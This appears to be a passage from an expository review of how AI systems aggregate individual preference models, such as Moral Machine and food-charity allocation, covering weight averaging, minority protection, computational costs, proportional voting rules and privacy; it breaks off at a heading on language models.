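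A designer could limit this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length before averaging. Ge and colleagues do this in their analysis because the scale of a person's utilities can't be inferred from rankings. Each voter then has the same overall influence, although a voter who cares about only one feature puts all of that influence on it. Rescaling also assumes that everyone cares equally about the decisions as a whole, which would be a strange assumption about, for example, a donor and the pantry that depends on the donation.

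### Compromises that no weights can choose

With more than two options, the summary model can also fail to select the option that most people would accept. A linear model ranks options along a single direction, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* explains that this can make some rankings impossible to produce with any weights.

Suppose four pantries are rated on closeness, poverty and time since the last donation. Three of them each score 1 on a different criterion and −½ on the other two. The fourth scores 0 on all three. Out of 100 voters, 34 care only about closeness, 33 only about poverty and 33 only about time, and their answers contain very little noise. Everyone ranks the fourth pantry second, and it beats each rival by at least 66 votes to 34. Both Copeland and Borda choose it.

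The averaged weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. They give the closest pantry a score of 0.01 and the middling one a score of 0, so the food goes to the closest pantry even though 66 people prefer the middling one. No other weights would fix this, because the middling pantry's features are the average of the other three pantries' features. Its score is therefore always the average of their scores and can never be the highest.

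The two pantries have almost the same total utility, but it is spread differently among the voters. The closest pantry is worth 1 to a third of them and −½ to the rest, while the middling pantry is worth 0 to everyone. Ge and colleagues define a risk-adjusted welfare, which is the average of the voters' utilities minus some multiple of their standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 0.71 for the closest pantry and zero for the middling one, so subtracting even 2% of it reverses the decision. This calculation needs more than the averaged weights, so a designer who expects to use it could also store the covariance of the voters' weights, which for the Moral Machine would be a 23-by-23 table.

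### How often the summary matched the vote

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step separately from the fitting step by running simulations with known weights. They compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner for the mean profile. With 10 features and five options, agreement rose with the number of voters, up to 93.9%. It reached 96.2% with three options, and 94.7% with five options and 20 features.

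These simulations were favourable to averaging, because the researchers drew the voters' weights from a normal distribution. Let m be the mean of that distribution, V its covariance and d the difference a − b. A randomly chosen voter's utility difference, including the noise, is then normal with mean m·d and variance 1 + dᵀVd. The share of the mean profile that prefers a is

Φ(m·d / √(1 + dᵀVd)).

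This share is above 50% exactly when m·d is positive, so with many voters the majority on every pair follows the averaged weights. Disagreement between voters moves the shares towards 50% but never past it. The 0.8/0.8/−2 example requires skewed preferences and the four pantries require separate clusters, so neither could arise in such a population.

Two effects probably contributed to the remaining 6% disagreement. First, Borda adds up vote shares instead of counting majorities, and a larger dᵀVd pulls a pair's shares closer to 50%. An unusual option that divides voters can therefore win every majority by small margins and still lose the Borda count. Second, the researchers had to estimate the mean profile by sampling rankings, which would sometimes have given the wrong winner in close contests.

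A pooled model would have done well in these simulations too. The researchers drew the features at random with no preferred direction, so by symmetry a pooled fit to enough answers would point in the same direction as m. The simulations therefore can't show that fitting separate models and averaging them is worth the extra work.

The Moral Machine data provide a harder test, since real people's weights need not follow a normal distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues again used Borda's choice on the mean profile as the target. They estimated it by repeatedly picking one of the 1.3 million voters at random and drawing a ranking from that voter's model. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model's choice matched the target 98.2% of the time with two options, falling gradually to 95.1% with ten.

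That is a good result for such a crude method. It suggests that a few voters with very large weights didn't dominate the average. But the test compares the summary with the fitted models, not with people's real choices. If 14 answers per person produced poor models, the vote and the summary would both contain those models' errors and could still agree 98% of the time.

An overall agreement rate also combines easy dilemmas with hard ones. Any sensible method will agree with the vote when nearly everyone wants the same thing, so the rate among dilemmas that split the voters would be more informative. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual models to data from four domains and found that Moral Machine participants differ in the direction of their preferences, while people in the kidney and food charity data differ mostly in strength. An average should lose little in those last two domains,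 because most people's weights point roughly the same way.

### What happens to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what averaging does when a population has two camps. Everyone in a camp has the same weight vector, which has length 1, and the options are spread evenly in all directions. The result depends only on the minority's share of the population and the angle between the two camps' vectors. The camps agree on everything at 0° and on nothing at 180°.

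A dispute is a pair of options on which the camps disagree. Feffer and colleagues show that the share of disputes the minority wins equals the angle between the averaged vector and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two camps' vectors. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Angle between camps | Pairs in dispute | Minority of 10% wins | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
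|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population. The gap widens as the camps move apart, so the minority loses most of its influence in the groups where the camps disagree most.

Proportional influence is a demanding standard, though. Having the voters' models vote on each pair wouldn't meet it, because the majority camp would win every dispute. Averaging lets the minority win when the majority is nearly indifferent and the minority isn't, which many people would consider an improvement. Feffer and colleagues note that using the median of each weight instead of the average would also let the majority win every time.

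They then let the camps misreport their weights, keeping the length at 1. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average exactly into line with its real preferences. For example, a minority of 30% can turn the average at most 25° away from the majority's report, and the majority can compensate by misreporting its own weights by up to 25° in the other direction. In any Nash equilibrium without randomised reports (a pair of reports that neither camp can improve on alone), the majority wins every dispute. If the camps are close in size and almost directly opposed, no such equilibrium exists.

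In this model, strategic reporting leaves the minority with only what it would get from a majority vote on each pair. It is less clear how far this applies to a real system. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that camp members don't need to coordinate, but each member must know which way the average points and how large the camps are. Visitors to the Moral Machine knew neither, and they answered 13 questions at a time instead of reporting weights. But the length of their weight vectors was not limited, so a visitor who answered with perfect consistency could gain influence without misreporting any preference. Strategic answers seem a more realistic concern among a few dozen food charity voters who know each other's views.

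Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a designer can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Nobody gains by lying if the system records only which option each voter's weights favour on each decision, and settles the decision by a rule under which extra support never hurts an option. Such rules don't use the sizes of the weights, so they lack the main attraction of averaging, which is that it responds to strong preferences.

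Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It picks one voter at random and does what that voter wants, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can replace this lottery if it chooses at random according to its own probabilities. The match is exact in most cases and as close as desired in the rest. When a single pair of options splits voters 70–30, for example, the designer sets the model's weights so that it picks the minority's option 30% of the time. Over the whole range of decisions, every voter gets the same expected utility as under the lottery.

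To compute these weights, the designer must know roughly which decisions the system will face. The system also has to choose randomly, and few people would want a car to leave a choice between lives to chance. If the car always took the higher-scoring option, the guarantee would disappear. Even with random choices, when a small group cares intensely and the majority barely cares, the total utility can fall far short of what averaging achieves. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four datasets.

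### Keeping several models

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of K models, for some small K. The mixture's profile is the average of the models' profiles, weighted by each model's share of the population. When K is 1, the mixture is an ordinary summary, and when K equals the number of voters, its profile can equal the mean profile.

A small K is enough for the examples above. In the 0.8/0.8/−2 case, a model with a value of 0.8 and a two-thirds share and a model with a value of −2 and a one-third share together give *a* exactly 53.3%. Three models reproduce the four-pantry profile, and Borda then chooses the middling pantry. Storing the covariance would be less effective. Using it in the formula for normally distributed weights raises the first example's estimate for *a* from 44.7% to 46.8%, which still favours *b*.

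Noothigattu and colleagues left open how to build the mixture. A designer could group voters with similar fitted weights, but with 14 answers per voter, the groups would partly reflect noise. It seems safer to fit the mixture directly to the answers, as expectation-maximisation does. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) lists several earlier papers on mixtures of Bradley-Terry and other random-utility models.

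They also asked how to aggregate a mixture, since Theorem 4.1 no longer applies. Two models with very little noise can reproduce the 55/45 example, in which 55 voters rank a, b, c and 45 rank b, c, a. The ranking a, b, c is more common than b, a, c, but b, c, a is more common than a, c, b, so neither a nor b swap-dominates the other. Plurality picks a and Borda picks b, so the designer again has to choose a voting rule, as in any per-voter design.

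The calculation looks manageable for rules that use only pairwise shares. The share that prefers a to b is the weighted average of the K values of Φ(β·(a − b)). With ten options and ten models, Borda or Copeland needs 450 of these values. Plurality is harder to compute under Thurstone-Mosteller, because the probability of coming first among many options has no simple formula.

Noothigattu and colleagues call the likely gain in accuracy from a mixture apparently mild, and their results limit it to 1.8 percentage points with two options and 4.9 with ten. But the dilemmas where the summary departs from the vote are probably ones that divide the voters. If the same group loses out in most of them, a mixture could matter a great deal to that group while barely changing overall accuracy.

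## What does each design cost to compute?

Noothigattu and colleagues accepted the summary model's errors to save time, so it matters how much time it saves. Either design uses computing resources to fit the models, store what a decision will need, and make the decision. Only the last step has to happen in the moments before a crash.

Let N be the number of voters, d the number of features, m the number of alternatives and C the total number of answers. The table gives the number of multiply-adds, the basic step in computing β·x. Each multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The figures are for the Moral Machine data with ten alternatives.

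| Design | Fitting, one pass over the answers | Numbers stored | Scoring the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-voter | 2Cd = 840 million | Nd = 30 million | Nmd = 300 million |
| Pooled | 2Cd = 840 million | d = 23 | md = 230 |
| Partially pooled | 2Cd + 2Nd² = 2.2 billion | Nd = 30 million | Nmd = 300 million |
| Summary | 2Cd = 840 million, plus Nd = 30 million additions at the end | d = 23 | md = 230 |

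### Fitting is cheap in every design

The per-voter and pooled designs require the same amount of computation per pass because both process each answer once. For each answer, the software computes β·(X − Z) and uses the result to adjust β. A hundred passes take 84 billion multiply-adds. A laptop processor can do tens of billions a second, so the arithmetic takes seconds, or perhaps minutes with ordinary software.

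A pooled fit can take less computation when many people answer the same questions. For example, the kidney study's 8,092 answers reduce to 28 pairs of counts. With per-voter models, though, the designer can add a voter, or refit the model of one who has changed her mind, without refitting anyone else's.

Partial pooling takes more computation because both the penalty for departing from the group mean and the update to the group covariance involve a d-by-d table for every voter. Estimating a full posterior distribution by repeated sampling could take thousands of passes, or trillions of multiply-adds, but that is still only hours of computing.

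Fractional votes also require more storage and more computation per decision. Describing the uncertainty in one voter's 23 weights takes 276 variances and covariances. For all the voters, that is 360 million numbers, or about 1.4 gigabytes, and using them takes about 8.5 billion multiply-adds per decision. Low-rank models reduce the computation. With three preference patterns, the software scores each alternative on the patterns once and then needs only three multiply-adds per voter and alternative, or 39 million in total.

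### Could a car consult 1.3 million models?

For their own linear models, Noothigattu and colleagues seem too pessimistic in writing that aggregating information from millions of voters in real time "will not do".

At four bytes per number, all the voters' weights fit in 120 megabytes. Scoring ten alternatives for everyone takes 300 million multiply-adds, or around a hundredth of a second of arithmetic on a laptop. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) used a laptop without a graphics processor to train neural networks to carry out voting rules. Their simplest network has about 500,000 weights, and one training run processed 3 million elections. At three multiply-adds per weight per election, that run took about 4.5 trillion multiply-adds, enough to score ten alternatives for the whole Moral Machine electorate 15,000 times.

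If each voter casts one predicted ballot, the software only has to compare scores and count votes. The mean profile requires more computation, because ten alternatives have 3.6 million possible rankings, which makes 4.7 trillion ranking probabilities for 1.3 million voters. Noothigattu and colleagues found even their sampled estimate of the profile too slow for real-time use. But they were applying the Borda rule, which doesn't need the rankings.

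### An exact shortcut for Borda

The Borda count adds up wins over rivals, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An alternative's expected score therefore only requires the probability that it beats each rival. In the mean profile, the average Borda score of a is exactly

B(a) = Σ (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(βᵢ·(a − b)),

where the outer sum runs over the rivals b and the inner one over the voters i. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, and the two shares in a pair add up to one, so the whole electorate needs 45 × 1,303,778, or about 59 million, evaluations of Φ.

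If each evaluation takes about 20 basic operations, the total is a little over a billion operations. A laptop should compute the whole decision in about a tenth of a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. A graphics processor, which does trillions of operations a second, would need about a millisecond.

The formula would also improve the test of the summary model, because some of the summary's disagreements with the vote may come from sampling error. Computing the exact Borda winner for all 3,000 test dilemmas would take about 176 billion evaluations of Φ, which a laptop could finish within about an hour.

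### Which other rules have a shortcut?

*Learning to Elect* (2021) divides most classical rules into those that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda, and those that use a table of pairwise results, such as Copeland and Kemeny. The shortcut works because Borda can be computed either way. Copeland can use the same 59 million evaluations.

In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah (2016) study voters who are unsure of their own preferences, so each vote is a probability distribution over rankings. They prove that the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest expected pairwise disagreements with the voters, depends only on the pairwise probabilities summed across voters. Finding that ranking is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of alternatives grows.

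Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* concludes that Kemeny elections are unlikely to be useful in practice, while Procaccia and Shah think that fast exact algorithms often make the difficulty unimportant. Procaccia and Shah seem to be right for ten alternatives, because a standard method builds the best ranking from 1,024 partial results, one for each subset of the alternatives. The food charity has hundreds of possible recipients, so it might have to use an approximation.

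Plurality requires the probability that each alternative comes first. Under Thurstone-Mosteller, this probability is an integral that has to be approximated, using about 30 utility levels per voter. That takes about 390 million evaluations of Φ, nearly seven times as many as Borda requires. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability is e^(β·a) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the alternatives, so 13 million exponentials are enough.

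Instant-runoff voting repeats the plurality calculation each time it eliminates an alternative. This works because both models are what Noothigattu and colleagues call consistent, meaning that dropping an alternative doesn't change the probabilities for rankings of the rest. Going from ten alternatives down to two takes at most 5.4 times as much computation as plurality alone.

Dodgson's rule has no comparable shortcut. It chooses the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives on people's ballots to beat every rival by majority. Young's rule chooses the one that needs the fewest ballots removed to do so. Both depend on whole rankings, so a designer using either rule for the mean profile would have to sample rankings.

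### Polling the models

A designer can also sample voters, as a pollster would. If n randomly drawn voters each contribute a number between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average misses the true average by t or more to

2e^(−2nt²).

A sample of 10,000 voters gives one pair's vote share to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence. For the same confidence about all 45 pairs at once, the margin is 2.1 points. Scoring ten alternatives with this sample takes 2.3 million multiply-adds, about 1/130 as many as using every voter's model.

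The size of the electorate doesn't appear in the formula, so 10,000 models would work equally well for a billion voters. Using each sampled voter's Φ(β·(a − b)) is better than drawing a ranking from that voter's model, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, because a drawn ranking turns a 60% preference into a yes or a no, which adds noise for no benefit.

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, work out how many complete ballots a pollster needs under different rules. Their margin of victory, ε, is the smallest share of ballots that would have to change for the winner to change. With m alternatives and an acceptable failure probability of δ, a sample proportional to the following quantities is large enough.

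| Rule | Sample size grows at most like |
|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ) / ε² |
| Borda | log(m/δ) / ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ) / ε² |
| Instant-runoff | m²(m + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

These are upper bounds, so instant-runoff may need far fewer ballots than the number in its row. For plurality and Borda, Bhattacharyya and Dey show that no method can work with far fewer.

Sampling works better than a summary model when the vote is reasonably clear but the averaged weights favor the losing option. In the four-pantry example, a sample of 100 models would show the 66% majority for the middling pantry over the closest one at least 99% of the time. A larger sample gets closer to the full vote, but adding voters doesn't remove the summary model's errors, because they depend on how people disagree. Sampling also lets the designer keep the voting rule she intended to use.

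Sampling voters' models is unreliable when the vote is close. If each model casts one ballot and the electorate splits 50.3% to 49.7%, a sample of 10,000 picks the real winner only about 73% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, and once the leader has less than about 50.14%, the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality exceeds the number of voters in the Moral Machine. Two cars with different samples could also make opposite choices in the same dilemma, which could not happen if they shared one summary model.

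Drawing one sample in advance and giving it to every car solves the consistency problem, but it requires storing 230,000 numbers. It also means the same 10,000 people decide every close case. A better option might be to poll the sample first and consult everybody only if the result falls within the margin of error. Most decisions would then take very little computation, but the car would still need enough time for a full vote in the worst case.

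### Training a model to imitate the vote

The designer could instead run the full vote on many invented dilemmas in advance and train a fast model to reproduce the results. Because this model learns from the vote's results, which weight averaging doesn't use, it could learn to choose a compromise that no average of the weights can.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou show that learning a voting rule takes little compute, but their networks wouldn't speed up a car's decision, because they take a list of ballots as input and every voter's model would have to produce a ranking first. Their largest elections, with 77 voters and seven alternatives, require 3,773 input numbers. The same encoding for the Moral Machine voters and ten alternatives would need 130 million.

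For a fixed electorate, however, the imitator doesn't need the ballots. The share of the mean profile that prefers a to b depends only on the 23 feature differences a − b, so the imitator can predict the share from those. A network with two layers of 128 units has about 20,000 weights. Predicting all 45 pairs takes under a million multiply-adds, and adding the predicted shares gives the Borda count. Computing the true shares for 3 million training pairs would take about 90 trillion multiply-adds and 4 trillion evaluations of Φ, which would take a laptop hours.

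The imitator could also be the mixture of K models that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. The designer would adjust the models and their population shares until the mixture's predictions match the vote, in effect creating a small electorate that votes like the large one. With 100 models, a decision takes only 23,000 multiply-adds and 4,500 evaluations of Φ. The fitting problem isn't concave, so the software might stop at a poor solution, but the designer can measure how poor it is.

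A network can imitate a voting rule accurately without having learned it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe how Burka and colleagues trained a network on plurality elections with three alternatives and seven voters. It matched the plurality winner 86% of the time but the Borda winner 95%. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's own networks were highly accurate but often violated anonymity, meaning that reordering the same ballots could change the result. Adding training examples that illustrated voting axioms didn't make the networks follow them better. An architecture that averages the ballots before processing them satisfies anonymity automatically.

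Their audit method would carry over with some changes. They sample 400 elections for each axiom and check whether the network obeys it. To test anonymity, they also shuffle the voters 50 times per election. An imitator that never sees the ballots can't fail the anonymity test, because shuffling the voters doesn't change its input. A designer could instead check that the imitator respects near-unanimous preferences and that its predicted shares for a over b and b over a add up to 100%, which the mixture guarantees. Passing all 400 random tests only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.75%, so rare kinds of dilemma need separate tests.

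The designer can also compare the imitator with the full vote on new dilemmas, and should report the errors by margin, because picking the loser of a 50.2–49.8 vote is much less worrying than overturning a 70–30 majority. The full vote takes only a fraction of a second, so the system could also use it to check every real decision after making it.

With linear models and ten alternatives, the vote is so fast to compute directly that there is little reason to train a model to imitate it. The case for imitation is stronger when each voter's model is large, as personalised reward models for language models can be. If every Moral Machine voter had a network with 500,000 weights instead of a linear model with 23, scoring ten alternatives for everyone would take about 6.5 trillion multiply-adds.

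## What becomes possible when each voter's model is kept?

Linear models make it practical to keep a separate model for each voter. The fullest trial of this so far is the system that Lee and colleagues built over a year with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity behind the pantry examples. The charity wanted to lighten its dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly, because 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient shortens volunteers' drives but can pass over people in greater need.

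### Twenty-three voters

Lee and colleagues recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. All but one were white. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. The charity had no contact details for them, so the staff of pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf.

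The models use seven features of a recipient organisation: travel time, number of clients, the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, and its donations over the past three months. Some participants also cared whether the food was common, such as bread, or rarer, such as meat, so they got a separate model for each type.

In the first session, participants answered 40–50 random comparisons while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers. Those who continued then wrote their own rule by giving points to each feature. Thirteen people later answered another 50–100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. Kahng and colleagues report roughly 100 answers per voter, which is about right for those thirteen, but the other ten voters had only six or seven answers for each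 weight in their models.

Fifteen participants reached a third session, where they chose whether the learned model or their own rule would vote for them. Beforehand, they answered 50 new comparisons as a test. A researcher showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

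For the 14 people with test results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. Some individual gaps were large. One volunteer's learned model got 56% right, hardly better than chance, while her written rule got 80%. If she had dropped out early, the learned model would still have voted on her behalf. This happened with the eight participants who left before the third session, so over a third of the voting models belonged to people who never had the chance to reject them.

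Some people chose between their own rule and a learned model for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he distrusted his case-by-case answers. One of the charity's managers found that comparisons made her think about daily operations such as travel time, whereas her written rule put more weight on poverty and income. She chose the learned model because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The method of asking had changed the view she expressed, which a designer who used only comparisons would not discover.

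### Group weights, a vote and a dispatcher

All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. Averaging their proposals gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors ranked themselves last or joint last, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

The system divides each group's share equally among its members. Out of 100 votes, each staff member's model casts about 15, each recipient's 3 and each donor's fewer than 2. Without weights, the three staff members would have had 13% of the vote between them.

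Lee and colleagues combined the models' rankings with the Borda count, partly because it is robust to prediction errors. Participants liked that every organisation got a score, although three had trouble thinking of any other method.

The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice. For each organisation, the screen shows its Borda score as a share of the maximum, its average rank from each stakeholder group, and any features on which it stands out. The top twelve often didn't include any group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

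Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018, with 380 eligible recipients.

| Measure | Human dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all recipients get equal numbers, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
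| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voting models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. Spreading food evenly is easy, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, but random choice doesn't favour poorer areas.

This is good evidence that the system improved on the dispatchers' habits, at least on past data. It doesn't show that separate models were necessary, because Lee and colleagues didn't test a pooled one. A pooled model might have produced a similar table. Two of the seven features record how much an organisation has received recently, and any model that favours organisations that have received little will spread donations around. Participants also agreed on many basics, such as giving priority to higher poverty and shorter distances.

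### Could a pooled model offer the same controls?

**Group weights** are the easiest to reproduce with a pooled model. The designer can reweight the data so that staff answers carry 46% of the total weight and each staff member counts equally. But the link with the Borda count breaks when scores depend on features, so the weights may not change decisions as intended. Changing the weights also means refitting the pooled model, whereas a per-voter system only has to add up the ballots again.

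**Explanations by group** need a design between the two, with one pooled model per group. A single pooled model can't show that volunteers ranked a pantry third and staff ranked it fortieth, but four group models could. They would still hide disagreement within each group, and seeing that disagreement turned out to be useful at the charity. Staff discovered that some of them had been favouring mid-sized organisations and others large ones. One employee also saw that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed, and suspected she had mostly been hearing from those who complained.

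**Removing a voter** is simple with separate models. If one volunteer withdraws, the designer deletes her weights, and the only other change is that each of the other five volunteers' models casts 3.8 votes instead of 3.2. With a pooled model, the designer can refit without her answers only if the system has kept everyone's original answers and a record of who gave them. Partial pooling makes removal harder because her answers helped estimate the group distribution, which affected everyone's weights. Lee and colleagues don't describe removing anyone, though they plan to explore a version that people can join or update at any time.

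**Inspection** is the hardest benefit to reproduce with a pooled model. Any voter can look at the pooled model's weights and check how often it agrees with her. The designer could also include a rule she has written, by using it to answer a hundred random comparisons and adding the answers to the data. But if she thinks the pooled model is wrong, she can't tell whether it misrepresents her views or whether other people disagree with her. With her own model, she can check that it represents her views correctly before the vote and argue about the disagreement afterwards. This depends on the model being simple enough to draw. Lee and colleagues used only 8–10 features and say that models with hundreds would need new methods of explanation.

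### A minority that loses every time

If 60% of voters want one thing in every decision and 40% want another, the 40% can lose every vote. Averaging the weights only partly helps, because it gives a minority less than its proportional share. The food charity's Borda count doesn't take account of which voters have been losing, although its models do take account of which pantries haven't received food lately.

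*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that spread wins among voters across a series of decisions. Voters mark the options they approve of. Suppose that in each of five decisions, three voters approve only x and two approve only z.

Sequential Phragmén, based on a Swedish proposal of 1894, gives each decision a load of 1, shared among the voters who approve of the chosen option. It picks the option whose supporters would then have the lowest maximum load. In the first decision, x would put ⅓ on each of its supporters and z would put ½ on each of its own, so x wins. In the second, x would raise its supporters' loads to ⅔, while z's supporters would have only ½, so z wins. In the third, x wins at ⅔ against 1. Each option wins one of the last two decisions, so the minority, who support z, win two of the five.

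The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal budget, and an option's supporters split its price. Proportional Approval Voting gives a voter 1 point for her first win, ½ for her second, ⅓ for her third and so on. It then picks the series of decisions with the highest total across voters. If three voters always favor x and two always favor the alternative, five decisions score 8.5 when x wins three and the alternative wins two, but 6.85 when x wins all five.

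| Rule | What it must know in advance | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | x, z, x, then one of each |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | x, x, x, z, z |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All the options and votes | Three x and two z, in any order |

Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén protects groups that agree only some of the time. If 40% of voters share an approved option in half the decisions, at least 20% of all decisions (rounded down to a whole number) must go to options that somebody in the group approves of. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand. A different member could be the satisfied one each time, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that any one member approves of that many decisions. Proportional Approval Voting does ensure this for at least one member, but a system that has to decide cases as they arrive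 can't use it.

All these rules depend on who lost last time. A pooled model might predict a 60–40 split in every decision, but it doesn't show whether the same 40% lose each time. A lottery like random dictatorship would give a permanent minority 40% of the wins on average without tracking anyone. But when everyone is equally likely to be in the minority each time, the lottery satisfies each voter only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for following the majority.

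Tracking outcomes also has drawbacks. Two identical cases can end differently because of what was decided in between, which seems acceptable when allocating bread but much less so when allocating kidneys. The rules also count each decision equally, so a minority could get its wins on matters it hardly cares about. And voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, which no proportional rule can fully prevent.

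### Countries as voters

Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. To get more answers per model, they trained one Plackett-Luce model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers and treated each country as a voter. They also trained a combined model on 100 answers from each country, so that no country dominated the data.

The main test had 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each. The country models mostly agreed about randomly chosen alternatives, so the researchers drew the alternatives from the 500, out of 240,000, that the models ranked most differently. Each country approved the alternative its model ranked highest. The combined model chose the alternative it scored highest.

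The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions. The two methods produced almost the same average satisfaction among the countries and almost the same inequality in satisfaction. Five rules designed to spread wins, including the three described above, produced much less inequality and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off.

The improvement came from the voting rule, which separate models made possible. Giving each country equal weight in the training data did not give it a proportional share of the decisions, and keeping separate models didn't help when the system simply counted their votes.

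The experiment is small, and Chandak and colleagues present it as a starting point. Each country's model is itself a pooled model, so a minority within a country has no vote, and Malta counts as much as India. Some of the disagreement between the models may not be real, since a model trained on little more than 100 answers will contain errors. Picking the alternatives on which the models differ most will tend to favor cases where those errors are large.

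Proportional rules may not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues applied them to real ballots from 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, and 169 sets of ballots from Colorado. Proportional Approval Voting distributed wins more equally than the usual count, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

### Stored profiles and predicted votes

A voter's weights are a compact record of her moral views, and they predict her answers to questions she was never asked. Group averages don't always hide an individual's views. The charity has three staff voters, so one who knows her own ranking of a pantry and one colleague's can work out the other colleague's from the average on the screen.

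*Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applies differential privacy to this kind of system. The method adds random noise so that the published result would be nearly as likely if one person's data had been different. The paper develops versions that protect either a single answer or everything a voter has contributed, and tests them on synthetic and Moral Machine data.

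This works much better for averages than for individual models. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. One voter can then change the average of N voters' weights by at most 2/N, and at a common privacy setting the noise needs to be about that size. That is roughly 0.0000015 with 1.3 million voters and 0.09 with 23, which is noticeable but perhaps tolerable. Hiding one voter's own weight would take noise of about 2, which is as large as the weight's entire range and would leave the weight unusable. Strong privacy therefore favours a summary or pooled model over separate ones.

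Keeping each model on its owner's phone and collecting only its ballots would give the model only limited protection. Each ballot is a set of comparisons, like the original survey, so anyone who stores enough of them can fit the model again. But sequential Phragmén doesn't require keeping old ballots, because one running load per voter is enough.

Consent is a separate problem, because a participant who lets a model vote for her has agreed to a procedure but may still object to a particular result. She may also have changed her mind. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports an interview with a member of another resource-allocation project, who said that many stakeholders' priorities were very different by the end of the questions. Someone might begin by caring only about resources near her, then start to wonder about poverty and income after seeing them in the comparisons. A model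 trained on her first answers would keep voting for a view she no longer holds. A pooled model can also be out of date, but nobody would mistake its output for her personal vote.

Designers can reduce the problem by setting expiry dates for models, telling people how their models voted and letting them override a vote. At the charity, almost all participants were glad that a human dispatcher made the final decision. One pointed out that a computer wouldn't know that people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies.

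### Does asking for preferences narrow participation?

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that systems built on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Its example is public school assignment in San Francisco, where families submit ranked lists of schools. A family can rank the schools but can't say that none of them is good enough, or that the city should improve the one nearby. The paper calls these lists a coarse and incomplete picture of what families need, and warns that a process can look democratic and still leave people unable to intervene when something goes wrong.

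The objection applies to both designs because voters answer the same questions in both. The food charity's participants could say how much poverty should count relative to distance, but the comparisons didn't let them suggest hiring drivers or asking donors to deliver. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* still allows for preference data. It suggests letting families help set the order of priority categories, such as siblings or neighbourhood, and having communities deliberate about which school factors people can weigh.

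Lee and colleagues' study offers a partial answer. The features in their models came from earlier research on what the charity's stakeholders considered fair, and comparing the models started discussions that a survey alone might not have. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. Lee and colleagues accept that polarised groups may also need open public deliberation.

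Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) give a broader reply in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They use social choice theory to analyse collective decisions, but say they don't mean to reduce democracy to adding up preferences. They want collective input at every stage of development, starting with whether to build the system. They think how much weight each group gets should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

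This answer concedes much of the objection, because the vote among models becomes one step in a longer process. Bachmann and colleagues don't test such a process, and it would take far more of people's time than fifty comparisons. At the food charity, a council could have begun with the 46% share for staff, which the participants settled without hearing from anyone who eats the food.

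## Which design is used for language models?

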